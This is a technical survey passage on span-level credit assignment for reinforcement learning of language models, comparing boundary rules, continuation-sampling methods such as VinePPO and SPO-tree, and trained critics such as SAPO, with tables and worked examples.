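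This takes little compute and gives feedback on when to stop, but it gives little feedback on the reasoning that produced the first answer. If a response never states a correct answer, the text before its first stated answer has no effect on training. The sign of the credit shows only whether the span ended in a correct answer, not how much the span changed the chance of success.

Adding Lee and colleagues' method to GRPO raised average accuracy on competition mathematics by 0.5, 1.5 and 4.1 points on three models. The cuts may not account for all of that gain, because the researchers also give partial reward to failed responses that reached the correct answer at some point. Without this partial reward, average accuracy fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, below the 56.95% of plain GRPO.

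### Four rules on one passage

Lines 3 and 4 of the bird problem contain a false sum and its correction:

> The gap closes by 14 + 16 = 20 km each hour, so they meet after 3 hours.
> Checking the sum: 14 + 16 is 30, so they meet after 2 hours.

The invented chance of success was 0.90 before the passage, 0.60 after its first line and 0.95 after its second. Suppose the model gave the correct "30" a probability of 0.92 and the wrong "20" a probability of 0.08, and the chance of success stayed at 0.90 until the model wrote "20". To keep counting simple, each word, number and symbol is one token, and punctuation doesn't count. A slash marks a boundary.

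| Rule | Spans | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Line breaks | The gap … 3 hours / Checking … 2 hours | −0.30 / +0.35 |
| Every 8 tokens | The gap closes by 14 + 16 = / 20 km each hour so they meet after / 3 hours Checking the sum 14 + 16 / is 30 so they meet after 2 hours | 0 / −0.30 / +0.32 / +0.03 |
| Every 2 unlikely tokens | The gap closes by 14 + 16 = / 20 km … 3 hours / Checking … 2 hours | 0 / −0.30 / +0.35 |
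| Entropy above 1.75 | The / gap closes … 3 hours / Checking … 2 hours | 0 / −0.30 / +0.35 |

The unlikely tokens here are "gap", "closes", "20", "each", "Checking" and "sum". Entropy exceeds 1.75 only before "gap" and "Checking".

Splitting at line breaks penalizes the correct start of the first sentence along with the false sum. The eight-token rule happens to cut just before "20", but it also rewards the wrong conclusion "3 hours" because that conclusion shares a span with the start of the check. The unlikely-token rule puts the correct start, the mistake and the correction in separate spans.

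The entropy rule makes no cut before "20", because the model gave the right answer a fairly high probability and happened to sample an unlikely wrong one. If "20" was the only alternative, the entropy is just 0.28. Token probability is a better signal for this kind of mistake. A search for stated final answers would find nowhere to cut, since "3 hours" and "2 hours" are only steps towards finding the distance.

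### Direct comparisons

Gao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text with four of these rules. All the training problems came from the geometry dataset Geo3K. The last column averages four broader tests of science and visual reasoning.

| Rule | Geo3K | LogicVista | MathVerse | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.60 | 39.15 | 30.58 | 71.24 |
| Line breaks | 41.60 | 46.09 | 42.13 | 71.33 |
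| Prompted steps | 41.60 | 48.10 | 42.77 | 71.76 |
| Unlikely tokens | 44.43 | 44.97 | 41.62 | 71.30 |
| Top 30% entropy | 52.75 | 47.30 | 45.81 | 72.36 |

Cutting by entropy looks far better than the other methods on Geo3K, but something other than boundary placement may have gone wrong there. Cutting at line breaks or prompted steps left Geo3K accuracy slightly below its starting point, even though training used the same kind of problem, yet raised accuracy on MathVerse by more than 11 points.

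Elsewhere the differences are modest. Cutting by entropy beats cutting at prompted steps by 3 points on MathVerse and 0.6 on the broader tests, and loses by 0.8 on LogicVista, or about four questions out of 450. The results have no error bars. The rules also produce different numbers of spans, and prompting for steps changes what the model writes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of where the cuts fall.

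Guo and colleagues compared rules for splitting responses on grade-school mathematics with a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Starting a new span every five unlikely tokens beat both line breaks and a fixed-count rule with three spans per response, even though it needed the fewest continuations. This conflicts with the results of Gao and colleagues, where the unlikely-token rule did worse than line breaks on two of the three main benchmarks. The two studies use different models, tasks and ways of estimating values. Guo and colleagues sample continuations at every boundary, so avoiding useless boundaries matters more in their method.

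They also varied the spacing of the cuts. Cutting every two unlikely tokens worked slightly better than every five, and every 100 was much worse. In a separate run with a 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems, accuracy kept rising after they switched from cutting every ten unlikely tokens to every five.

Chai and colleagues tested their rules on three tasks with 2-billion-parameter models. The first two rows of the table give scores from a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. The last row gives the percentage of programming problems the language model solved in one attempt.

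| Task | Token-level PPO | Fixed count | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.83 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| Chat | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.64 | not tested |
| Code | 4.92 | 5.45 | 5.56 | 5.26 |

The default rule cuts the response into spans of a fixed number of tokens, but this choice is based on the summarization results. Cutting by grammar did better on chat and code. Every rule beat token-level PPO, usually by much more than the gap between rules, so using spans at all mattered more than the rule for choosing them.

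The best span length in these experiments varied with the task and the evaluation method. For summaries, which average about 35 tokens, treating the whole response as one span gave the highest reward-model score, but five-token spans did best when GPT-4 judged the summaries. For chat, ten-token spans scored best.

The two entropy methods gave conflicting results on span length. Gao and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they increased the share of positions with a cut from 10% to 30%, which shortens the average span from 10 tokens to about 3.3, and fell when they cut more often. Yin and colleagues got much better results with spans averaging 10 to 22 tokens than with shorter ones. One possible reason is that Yin and colleagues train a model to give each span its own reward, which is hard when the span is a fragment of a phrase, whereas a critic only has to predict success from the whole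 prefix.

### Does a span have to make sense?

Yin and colleagues attribute their results partly to entropy-based spans being complete units of meaning that a reward model can judge, whereas a token may be only a piece of a word. They also tested a rule that cuts at punctuation, including commas and colons, which produces spans that are roughly clauses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the win rate adjusted for response length was 31.1% for entropy-based spans, 27.8% for single tokens, 27.1% for whole responses and 25.6% for clauses. Clauses did worst, although they are at least as complete in meaning as entropy-based spans. The gap was smaller on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, where clauses scored 32.8% and entropy-based spans 34.0%.

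Gao and colleagues' argument has a similar problem. They describe their spans as coherent reasoning steps, but cutting at 30% of tokens makes the average span about 3.3 tokens long. If the cuts fell at random, three in ten spans would be a single token. A span of average length could hold a phrase like "The gap closes", but not a whole reasoning step. Line breaks and prompted steps come much closer to complete steps, and both had lower average scores.

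Some results favour meaningful units. Chai and colleagues found that splitting by grammar beat splitting by fixed token counts on chat and code, though by only 0.11 percentage points on code. In a tool-use experiment by Kumar and colleagues, cutting at line breaks narrowly beat cutting at random positions. Together, these experiments suggest that units don't need coherent meaning and that it helps a little at most. Entropy-based cuts may instead work because they fall where the outcome is still open.

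### Do uncertain positions mark the steps that matter?

The idea that a few uncertain tokens determine the course of a solution predates these methods. Gao and colleagues take it from 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that a minority of high-entropy tokens act as forks, while most low-entropy tokens continue along a path already set.

To test whether forks coincide with changes in value, Gao and colleagues measured lift, the share of high-entropy tokens with a large jump in value divided by the share of all tokens with one. If 10% of all tokens have a large jump and 15% of high-entropy tokens do, lift is 1.5. Lift was above 1 among the most uncertain tokens and grew as they raised the entropy threshold. However, the jumps are changes in a critic's predictions, which may differ from changes in the real chance of success.

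In *Beyond Sharpening*, Fan (2026) tried to identify key steps across several models using token entropy, simple text cues and linear probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. Fan measured each signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen key step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The signals scored between 0.51 and 0.66, below the 0.75 that Fan considers necessary in practice.

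These findings can both be true. Suppose one step in ten is key, and the scores of key and ordinary steps follow bell curves of equal width. At an AUROC of 0.66, cutting at the top 30% of scores would find about half of the key steps, a lift of about 1.7 over random cuts, but only one cut in six would be at a key step. At an AUROC of 0.51, the same rule would find 31% of the key steps, barely more than the 30% expected from random cuts.

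A weak signal is a smaller problem for span credit than for Fan's intended use, intervening while the model is writing. A span method estimates the value at each boundary, so a badly placed cut wastes an estimate but does not label an ordinary step as important. Missing a key step spreads its credit over the neighbouring steps.

Fan's other measurements also favour spans over single tokens. The success rate of continuations varied 1.5 to 3.9 times as much across spans as across tokens. Fan also looked at single tokens that turned a wrong answer into a right one when the model always took its most likely next token. Under ordinary sampling, changing such a token altered the success rate by only −0.01 to +0.04. A token can decide the outcome of one path and still have little effect on value, which is an average over all paths.

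Evidence on training only on forking tokens is mixed. Fan got 59.0% on a mathematics benchmark by updating only these tokens, compared with 64.1% for ordinary GRPO. Guo and colleagues restricted GRPO's updates to tokens with probability below 0.9, and accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. The experiments used different models, tasks and ways of selecting tokens, so it is unclear whether training should also update the other tokens.

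### Choosing a rule

No rule wins everywhere, so the choice depends mainly on how the algorithm gets its values and what kind of text the model writes.

| Situation | Reasonable first choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Short responses, values from continuations | A cut after every five unlikely tokens | Harmless synonyms use up boundaries |
| Long responses, values from continuations | Fixed spans of several hundred tokens | Good and bad steps share credit |
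| Values from a critic | An entropy threshold set before sampling | Rare slips by a confident model go unmarked |
| Frequent revisions of a stated answer | A cut at each stated answer | Little feedback on the first attempt |
| Code | Fixed spans of about ten tokens, then a parser | The parser may add little |
| Tool use | A cut at each tool call | Long reasoning between calls stays in one span |

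Any more elaborate rule for placing boundaries should outperform placing the same number at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a gain comes from better placement or from having more or fewer spans.

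## Measuring a span's contribution by sampling continuations

Placing the boundaries leaves the value at each one unknown. The most direct way to estimate it is to return the model to a boundary, let it finish the response several times and count how often it succeeds:

1. Give the model the prompt and its own response up to the boundary.
2. Sample $N$ continuations, each running to a final answer.
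3. Check the answers and average the rewards.
4. Subtract the average before each span from the average after it.

With $R_k^{(j)}$ for the reward of continuation $j$ from the boundary where span $k$ begins, the estimates are

$$\hat V(S_k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat A_k = \hat V(S_{k+1}) - \hat V(S_k).$$

The end of the last span needs no continuations, because the checker has already graded the finished response.

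In the bird problem, the value was 0.90 before the false sum in line 3 and 0.60 after it. If eight of nine continuations sampled from just before line 3 succeed, and five of nine sampled from just after it succeed, the line's estimated credit is 5/9 − 8/9, or −0.33, compared with a true credit of −0.30.

This procedure doesn't need a critic or anyone to judge whether a step is correct. It does need a way to return to an earlier state, which most reinforcement-learning environments lack. A robot that has dropped a glass, for example, can't go back to the moment before. With text, the algorithm can return to an earlier state just by feeding the prefix to the model again.

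### VinePPO

Kazemnejad and colleagues built this procedure into PPO in 2024 and published the result, VinePPO, in 2025. VinePPO replaces the critic with nine continuations per boundary and leaves the rest of PPO unchanged. It uses the continuations only to estimate values.

The policy gradient is unbiased for any number of continuations $N$, even one, because each new continuation from a prefix succeeds with probability equal to the prefix's value. A small $N$ only makes the estimate noisier.

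The VinePPO experiments trained RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Each training step used eight responses to each of 64 problems, with at most 1,024 tokens per response. VinePPO had higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE for both models on both datasets, with a larger lead on MATH.

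Sampling so many continuations slows down each step, but VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH:

| Model | PPO, seconds per step | VinePPO, seconds per step | Reduction in steps | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 | 380 | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 | 583 | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The 7B figures are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer steps, each taking 1.87 times as long, gives a 1.5-fold time saving. The same calculation for the smaller model gives a 1.9-fold saving instead of the reported threefold one. Step times may have varied during training, which could explain the mismatch, but the threefold figure is less certain as a result. The timings compare VinePPO only with PPO, and GRPO's steps take less compute than PPO's.

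VinePPO also generalized better than the other methods, with higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy. It learned faster when sampling was more random, while PPO's training broke down at the most random setting.

### How noisy the estimates are

With a reward of 0 or 1, each continuation is like a toss of a biased coin. The standard error of a value estimate, which is the typical size of its error, is

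$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}}.$$

With nine continuations and a value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.167. Subtracting two such estimates combines their errors, so the difference has a standard error of 0.236. The next table applies the formula to the earlier example, where the value was 0.50 at the prompt and 0.55, 0.25 and 0.75 after the first three spans. The last column gives the number of continuations per boundary needed to put the advantage two standard errors from zero.

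| Span | True advantage | Standard error with 9 continuations | Continuations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | 0.24 | about 800 |
| 2 | −0.30 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 3 | +0.50 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 4, if the answer is correct | +0.25 | 0.14 | 12 |

Nine continuations are usually enough to detect the contribution of span 3, which rescued the solution, but too few to reliably detect the small contribution of span 1. Span 1's estimated advantage is negative about a third of the time.

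Training can still work because it averages over many spans. An error that makes one useful span look harmful is as likely to make a similar span in another response look better than it is. The estimates are also much more precise at boundaries where the outcome is nearly certain. At a value of 0.95, the standard error with nine continuations is 0.07.

Such boundaries seem to be common. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO's estimates with averages over 256 continuations and found that 70–90% were within 0.05. With nine continuations, the estimates closest to 0.5 are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away, so this many estimates could be that accurate only if most prefixes have values well away from 0.5. Values also become easier to estimate later in a solution, because the model has fewer plausible ways to continue.

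For the 1.1B model, accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine. The run with nine was the most efficient in total time, even though its steps were slower.

Individual credits still need careful interpretation. In one of their examples, the model combines two fractions correctly, yet one routine step gets −0.3 and the next gets +0.4. The researchers don't describe either step as a real mistake or insight. The model may have been more likely to make a mistake at the boundary between the two steps, but an estimate that happened to be too low there would produce the same pattern.

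### What the continuations cost

A continuation from early in the response is nearly as long as the response itself, while one from near the end is short. Suppose a response has $K$ equal spans, and continuations are about as long as the text they replace. The continuations from all $K$ starting points then need

$$N \times \frac{K+1}{2}$$

times as many tokens as the original response. For ten spans and nine continuations, that is 49.5 times. Resolving an advantage of 0.05 with 800 continuations per boundary would take 4,400 times.

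MATH solutions have about eight steps on average, so VinePPO generates roughly 40 times the tokens of the original responses, but its training steps took only 1.9 times as long as PPO's for the 7B model. One reason is that the continuations don't depend on each other, so the hardware can generate many at once. Kazemnejad and colleagues generated up to 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 GPUs.

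Sampling continuations takes much more compute when the reasoning is long. Measuring ten spans in a 20,000-token response would require about a million extra tokens. For a batch of 512 such responses, the continuations would take 4.7 hours per training step at that top speed, and generation usually slows down as the text gets longer.

The easiest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer boundaries. SPO-chain, the chain version of Guo and colleagues' Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), samples independent continuations as VinePPO does, but from fewer places, because it ends a span only after every five unlikely tokens. With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, it spent less time generating text than VinePPO and was more accurate. Its score of 56.7% was 6 to 12 points above PPO and GRPO. Part of that lead comes from updating only the unlikely tokens, since GRPO with the same restriction came within about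 3 points. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain performed about as well as VinePPO while using far fewer spans.

### Reusing continuations in a tree

VinePPO and SPO-chain generate many continuations that never train the model directly. Guo and colleagues avoid this waste with SPO-tree, in which the model writes six alternative first spans, six continuations of each span, and six completions of each continuation. This 6-6-6 layout contains 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 spans, which form 216 complete responses.

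The algorithm fills in the values from the end of the tree backwards. The value of a completed response is its reward, and the value after any earlier span is the average over its children, the spans that continue it:

$$\hat V(n) = \begin{cases} R(n) & \text{if span } n \text{ completes a response,} \\ \text{average of } \hat V \text{ over the children of } n & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A span's advantage is its value minus the mean value of all the spans sampled from the same prefix. Suppose four of the six completions of a second-layer span are correct, so its value is 0.67, and the five alternative spans have values of 0.50, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 0.33. The mean of all six values is 0.50, so the span's advantage is +0.17. As in GRPO, the mean includes the span itself, which shrinks advantages by a sixth on average in a group of six.

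Sharing prefixes saves tokens. If the three layers have equal lengths, the tree uses as many tokens as 86 full responses, rather than the 216 that independent sampling would need. The saving per scored span is larger, because the tree generates each span once and gives it an advantage. To score the three spans of a single response with nine continuations per boundary, the chain method generates 19 times the length of that response, so each score takes 19 times as many tokens as in the tree.

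The estimates differ in precision, however. The value after a second-layer span is estimated from only six completions, which gives a standard error of 0.20 when the value is 0.5. A first-layer span has 36 completions below it, but they come in groups of six that share a second-layer span, so they carry less information than 36 independent ones. For example, if the values after the second-layer spans vary with a standard deviation of 0.22, the 36 completions give about the same precision as 18 independent ones. Guo and colleagues argue that the layout still puts samples where they are most needed, because more of the solution is undecided early on.

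Training on 216 responses to one question at once could also make the model overfit to that question. They therefore spread each tree's responses over eight training rounds, using at most 32 per question in each round. By the later rounds, the model has changed since it generated the responses, so the estimated values are slightly out of date.

On GSM8K, trees with 4-4-4, 6-6-6 and 8-8-8 layouts reached similar accuracy in the same amount of time. Smaller trees were ahead early in training, and larger ones were ahead later.

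### SPO-tree on longer solutions

For longer reasoning, Guo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions. They limited its output to about 2,000 tokens (2K) during training and later raised the limit to 4K. The table shows the share of problems it solved on MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) under three output limits at test time.

| Limit at test time | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
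|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 0.566 | 0.620 | 0.736 |
| 4K | 0.740 | 0.752 | 0.828 |
| 32K | 0.838 | 0.840 | 0.848 |

SPO-tree leads GRPO by 11.6 points at 2K and 7.6 at 4K, but by only 0.8 at 32K, which is four problems out of 500. With the longer 32K limit, even the untrained model solves almost as many problems. SPO-tree therefore mainly helped the model reach answers sooner, and there is little sign that it helped the model solve harder problems. On AIME 2024, a harder contest with 30 problems, SPO-tree and GRPO tied at both 4K and 32K.

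A short length limit during training may explain part of this pattern. DeepScaleR, a GRPO-trained version of the same starting model, was trained on more data, with length limits that rose from 8K to 24K. It scored 0.878 on MATH500 at 32K but only 0.538 at 2K. The comparison in the table also doesn't isolate the effect of span credit, because SPO-tree updated only unlikely tokens while GRPO updated all of them.

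### Other ways to build and use trees

Many later methods use the same recursive averages but differ in where they branch. *TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) samples eight continuations at each of three levels, with at most 384 tokens per level. After 360 training steps with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, TreeRPO beat GRPO by an average of 2.9 points on four benchmarks, with responses 18.1% shorter. But GRPO sampled only eight responses per question. A full tree contains about 24 times as many tokens if no branch finishes early, so the two methods can use very different amounts of computation over the same number of steps.

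TreeRL offers a fairer comparison. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, first generate complete responses and then start new branches at the tokens that the model found most surprising. Their layout produces 30 responses for about the same number of generated tokens as 16 independent ones. A span's credit is the sum of two differences: its value minus the average for the whole question, and its value minus that of the span before it. Average accuracy on six mathematics and coding benchmarks rose as follows:

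| Starting model | Independent responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-2.5-7B | 64.5 | 65.8 |

These gains are smaller than SPO's largest, but they were measured at an equal generation budget. TreeRL still does more computation in the update, because it trains on 30 responses instead of 16.

An ordinary GRPO group already contains a small tree, since some of its responses begin with the same words. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use it to estimate values without generating anything extra. Their method, TEMPO, sets the value of a prefix to the average reward of all responses that share it. It then adds the change in value across each token to GRPO's usual credit:

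$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R) + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

The extra term is zero except where responses diverge. TEMPO reached 87.0% accuracy on MATH with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 82.4% for GRPO, and 91.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 87.6% for GRPO. It also gained about 3 points on medical exam questions.

It's unclear why TEMPO's gains are so large. Independently sampled responses tend to diverge early, and once a response is the only one with its prefix, its estimated value is just its own final reward. The token where it diverges then gets credit for everything that follows, whether or not that token affected the outcome. TEMPO therefore measures little about the middle or end of a long solution.

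Trees also provide no learning signal when all their responses get the same reward. *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026) gives less weight to such trees and tries to repair those in which every response fails. The model writes a critique of its partial solution and then continues with the critique in its prompt, and the algorithm adds these new attempts to the tree. It averaged 37.5% accuracy on four benchmarks, compared with 35.6% for TreeRPO and 32.7% for GRPO. However, the model won't normally have a critique, and the new attempts don't estimate its chance of success from the partial solution alone, so the repaired values are probably too high.

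Some methods choose the branches to fit the task. *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) has the model propose several ideas for an algorithm and write several programs for each. An idea gets credit according to how well its programs perform, so a good idea can still get credit when one of its programs is badly written. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) applies the recursive averages to diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps, so a branch begins from partly filled-in text instead of a prefix.

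Other work focuses on the sampling budget. *TRACE* (2026) trains a predictor to decide which prompts and prefixes should get more continuations. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), TreePO saves computation by processing each shared prefix once. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) describes another method, LATR, which removes near-identical branches. Comparing such branches reveals little about which choices matter, so generating them wastes tokens.

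### A single boundary near the end

Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, consider VinePPO and SPO too compute-intensive for modern long reasoning. They use one boundary per response, 90% of the way through the reasoning, and sample eight continuations from it. Because these are short, total generation only about doubles. They then replace the original response's reward with the average reward of the continuations and run GRPO as usual.

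This removes much of the effect of chance near the end of a response. On hard problems, when the researchers cut off correct responses at the 90% point and sampled new continuations, only 74% of the continuations reached the right answer. Many incorrect responses had also been on course to reach the right answer.

Replacing the reward with an average over continuations reduces noise for the text before the boundary without changing the expected gradient. But the last tenth of the original response now gets its credit from other continuations, so that credit doesn't depend on what the model wrote there. The method partly makes up for this by swapping in a correct continuation when a response has a good average but a wrong answer.

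The researchers trained two 30-billion-parameter models, each on mathematics and on coding. Their method beat GRPO on eight of ten benchmark comparisons, tied on one and lost one by 0.2 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2025, where one model rose from 89.2% to 93.8%. They chose the best checkpoint from each run by its scores on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

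Drawing more samples did not generally improve GRPO. With 128 responses per problem instead of the usual 16, it did worse on eight of the ten comparisons, even though each step took eight times as much compute. In these runs, extra tokens were more useful for re-estimating rewards than for producing more responses.

Placing the boundary at 50% or 75% worked nearly as well as 90%, though the continuations took more compute. Training with the boundary at 25% or earlier made the model worse. The researchers attribute this to noise, since continuations from so early mostly measure how hard the problem is. Using two continuations gave most of the benefit on AIME 2026, scoring 94.6%, compared with 95.4% for eight and 91.5% for GRPO.

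### Does re-feeding a prefix restore the same state?

Sampling continuations assumes that feeding the prefix back to the model restores its earlier state. The text is the same, but the calculations may differ slightly. As a model writes, it caches intermediate results for every token. If the algorithm submits the text as a new prompt, the hardware recomputes those results and may add the numbers in a different order. Because computers round after each addition, this can slightly change the next-token probabilities. Occasionally the sampler then draws a different token, which changes the rest of the continuation.

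Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on GSM8K problems with three models, testing single tokens at positions where the model's top two choices were close. A token's credit was the average reward of continuations after it, minus the average after the best alternative. Matteson estimated each credit three times with the same random seeds: by resuming from the cache, by repeating that run, and by clearing the cache and re-feeding the text.

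In the main test, with four continuations per option, 15.1% of the estimates changed sign when Matteson repeated the run, and 33.8% changed sign when Matteson re-fed the text. These figures include changes to or from zero. Across six set-ups, re-feeding the text changed credits 14 to 28 percentage points more often than repeating the run did. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and at most 6.2% of the re-fed estimates switched between positive and negative.

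The changes roughly cancelled out, with an average difference of −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But re-feeding affected which tokens looked critical. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the overlap between the resumed and re-fed selections ranged from 0.34 to 0.90, where 1 means identical sets. Repeating the run gave overlaps of 0.63 to 0.96.

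Batch-invariant kernels removed the problem. These are low-level routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of what else the hardware is processing. With them, all three runs gave identical results at all 395 positions tested, although Matteson tried only one model and set-up. The routines make generation somewhat slower. Concern about re-feeding could benefit a tool Matteson develops for saving model states, but Matteson recommends these routines ahead of it.

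The findings show that re-fed estimates are hard to reproduce, but not necessarily less accurate. A continuation that takes a different path is still a sample from almost the same distribution, so re-feeding has much the same effect as changing the random seed. It probably adds little to the sampling noise that any estimate from a few continuations already has.

The same rounding differences arise when a span method re-feeds the prefix at each boundary. The rates may differ, because Matteson chose positions where no token was clearly the most likely and compared two tokens from the same prefix, not the values before and after a span. Branching a tree directly from cached text avoids most of the problem. For other methods, the near-zero average error is reassuring because training averages over thousands of spans.

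Picking out individual spans as decisive is riskier, because sampling noise alone can make a span look decisive. If the value is 0.5 both before and after a span, estimates from nine continuations at each boundary will still differ by at least 0.5 about 3% of the time. Among 1,000 spans with no effect, about 31 would therefore look decisive. Before training only on selected spans, an algorithm should estimate their advantages again with new continuations, because the original estimates are likely to be exaggerated by the selection.

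## Predicting a span's contribution with a trained model

Using a trained model to predict the value at each boundary, or to assign each span its own reward, avoids most of the computation that continuations require. The accuracy of the credits is then limited by the accuracy of the model.

### Why an accurate critic can rank steps badly

PPO already trains a critic that could predict a span's contribution. To check the critic's predictions, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations after each step of math solutions written by a model and treated the average reward as the true value. This average has a standard error of at most 0.03.

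By one common measure, the critics did well. Explained variance compares a critic's squared errors with the spread of the true values:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum (V - \hat V)^2}{\sum (V - \bar V)^2},$$

where $\bar V$ is the mean true value. A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. The critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

The 7B model's critic also did poorly in other tests on MATH. Even late in training, only about 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the true value, and it often assigned high values to prefixes that had almost no chance of success. Its errors were larger later in the solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it memorizes typical openings and generalizes poorly to the more varied steps that follow.

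The critic did worst on a ranking test. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic predicted the highest value for the best one. Random guessing would succeed one time in five, and for most of training the critic did little better. The researchers could identify the best step much more reliably using estimates from nine continuations, so the steps differed enough to tell apart.

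A critic can have high explained variance and still fail this test, because most of the variance can come from differences in problem difficulty. Suppose half the problems are easy, with prefixes worth 0.7 or 1.0 equally often, and half are hard, with prefixes worth 0 or 0.3 equally often. A critic that only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones predicts 0.85 for every easy prefix and 0.15 for every hard one. Its squared error is always 0.15² = 0.0225, and the true values have a variance of 0.145, so its explained variance is 0.84 even though it gives all five candidate steps the same score.

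This critic's error of 0.15 is about the same as the standard error from averaging nine continuations of a prefix worth 0.7, which is 0.153. But sampling errors are random and cancel over many responses, while the critic's errors depend on the text, so it makes similar errors on similar steps.

Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO worked best in these experiments with $\lambda = 1$, which makes each token's credit $R - \hat V(s_t)$. PPO therefore used the critic's prediction only as a baseline, not to compare steps, so a poor prediction only gave a poor baseline. VinePPO instead uses the change in value across a step. The two methods therefore differ in how they calculate credit as well as in the accuracy of their values, although the researchers present value estimation as the only difference.

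### Training the critic at boundaries

Gao and colleagues train and use the critic only at span boundaries. Their method, Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization (SAPO), computes the change in prediction across each span and then adds up the later changes with shrinking weights:

$$\delta_k = \hat V(S_{k+1}) - \hat V(S_k), \qquad \hat A_k = \delta_k + \lambda\delta_{k+1} + \dots + \lambda^{K-k}\delta_K,$$

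with $R$ in place of the prediction after the last span. This is generalized advantage estimation with spans instead of tokens. Every token in span $k$ receives $\hat A_k$, and the critic learns by minimizing

$$L_V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat V(S_k) - \hat R_k\big)^2, \qquad \hat R_k = \hat A_k + \hat V(S_k),$$

where the targets $\hat R_k$ stay fixed during the update.

Applying $\lambda$ once per span instead of once per token gives the final reward much more influence on the credit early text receives. In the 120-token example with four spans, $\lambda = 0.95$ gives the last change in value a weight of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 in the first span's credit. With token-level estimation, its weight in the first token's credit would be about 0.002.

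A high $\lambda$ also mixes later spans' contributions into the credit. Span 2 of the example lowered the chance of success from 0.55 to 0.25, span 3 raised it to 0.75, and the answer was correct. Even with a perfect critic, span 2 receives

$$-0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.95^2 \times 0.25 = +0.40.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ would give it −0.30, its own contribution, but only because this critic is perfect.

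SAPO uses $\lambda = 0.99$ and cuts at about 30% of tokens, so a 600-token response has about 180 spans. The final change in value then has a weight of about 16% in the first span's credit. SAPO's credits are therefore a compromise between each span's own contribution and the final outcome. The PPO baseline used $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, which reduces the weight to practically zero over the same distance. The comparison with PPO therefore tests the change from tokens to spans and the change in $\lambda$ together.

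The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text, trained on geometry problems from Geo3K. The averages cover six benchmarks, including Geo3K. VC-PPO is the PPO variant by Yuan and colleagues that trains the critic with $\lambda = 1$.

| Method | 3B average | 7B average | 3B on Geo3K | 7B on Geo3K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.15 | 37.94 | 27.29 | 42.60 |
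| PPO | 31.19 | 42.39 | 21.80 | 42.60 |
| VC-PPO | 35.24 | 44.20 | 34.94 | 48.75 |
| GRPO | 37.97 | 45.96 | 40.60 | 51.58 |
| SAPO | 40.23 | 46.90 | 46.26 | 52.75 |

After PPO training, the 3B model did worse than before on the kind of problem it was trained on, so SAPO's large lead over PPO is weak evidence for the value of spans. Gao and colleagues report that the model's responses became very short early in PPO training.

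GRPO is a stronger baseline, and SAPO beats it by an average of 2.3 points at 3B and 0.9 at 7B. GRPO still scored higher on two of the six benchmarks at 3B and on one at 7B. Span credit may not be the main reason for SAPO's lead, because SAPO also changes the importance ratio. Without that change, the 7B model trained with SAPO scored below GRPO on all three benchmarks tested.

With a newer 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, SAPO averaged 67.4 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.0 for GRPO. On GSM8K, a text-only mathematics benchmark, it beat VinePPO by 4.1 points with DeepSeekMath 7B, but the VinePPO score came from earlier publications, so differences in training set-up could explain part of that gap.

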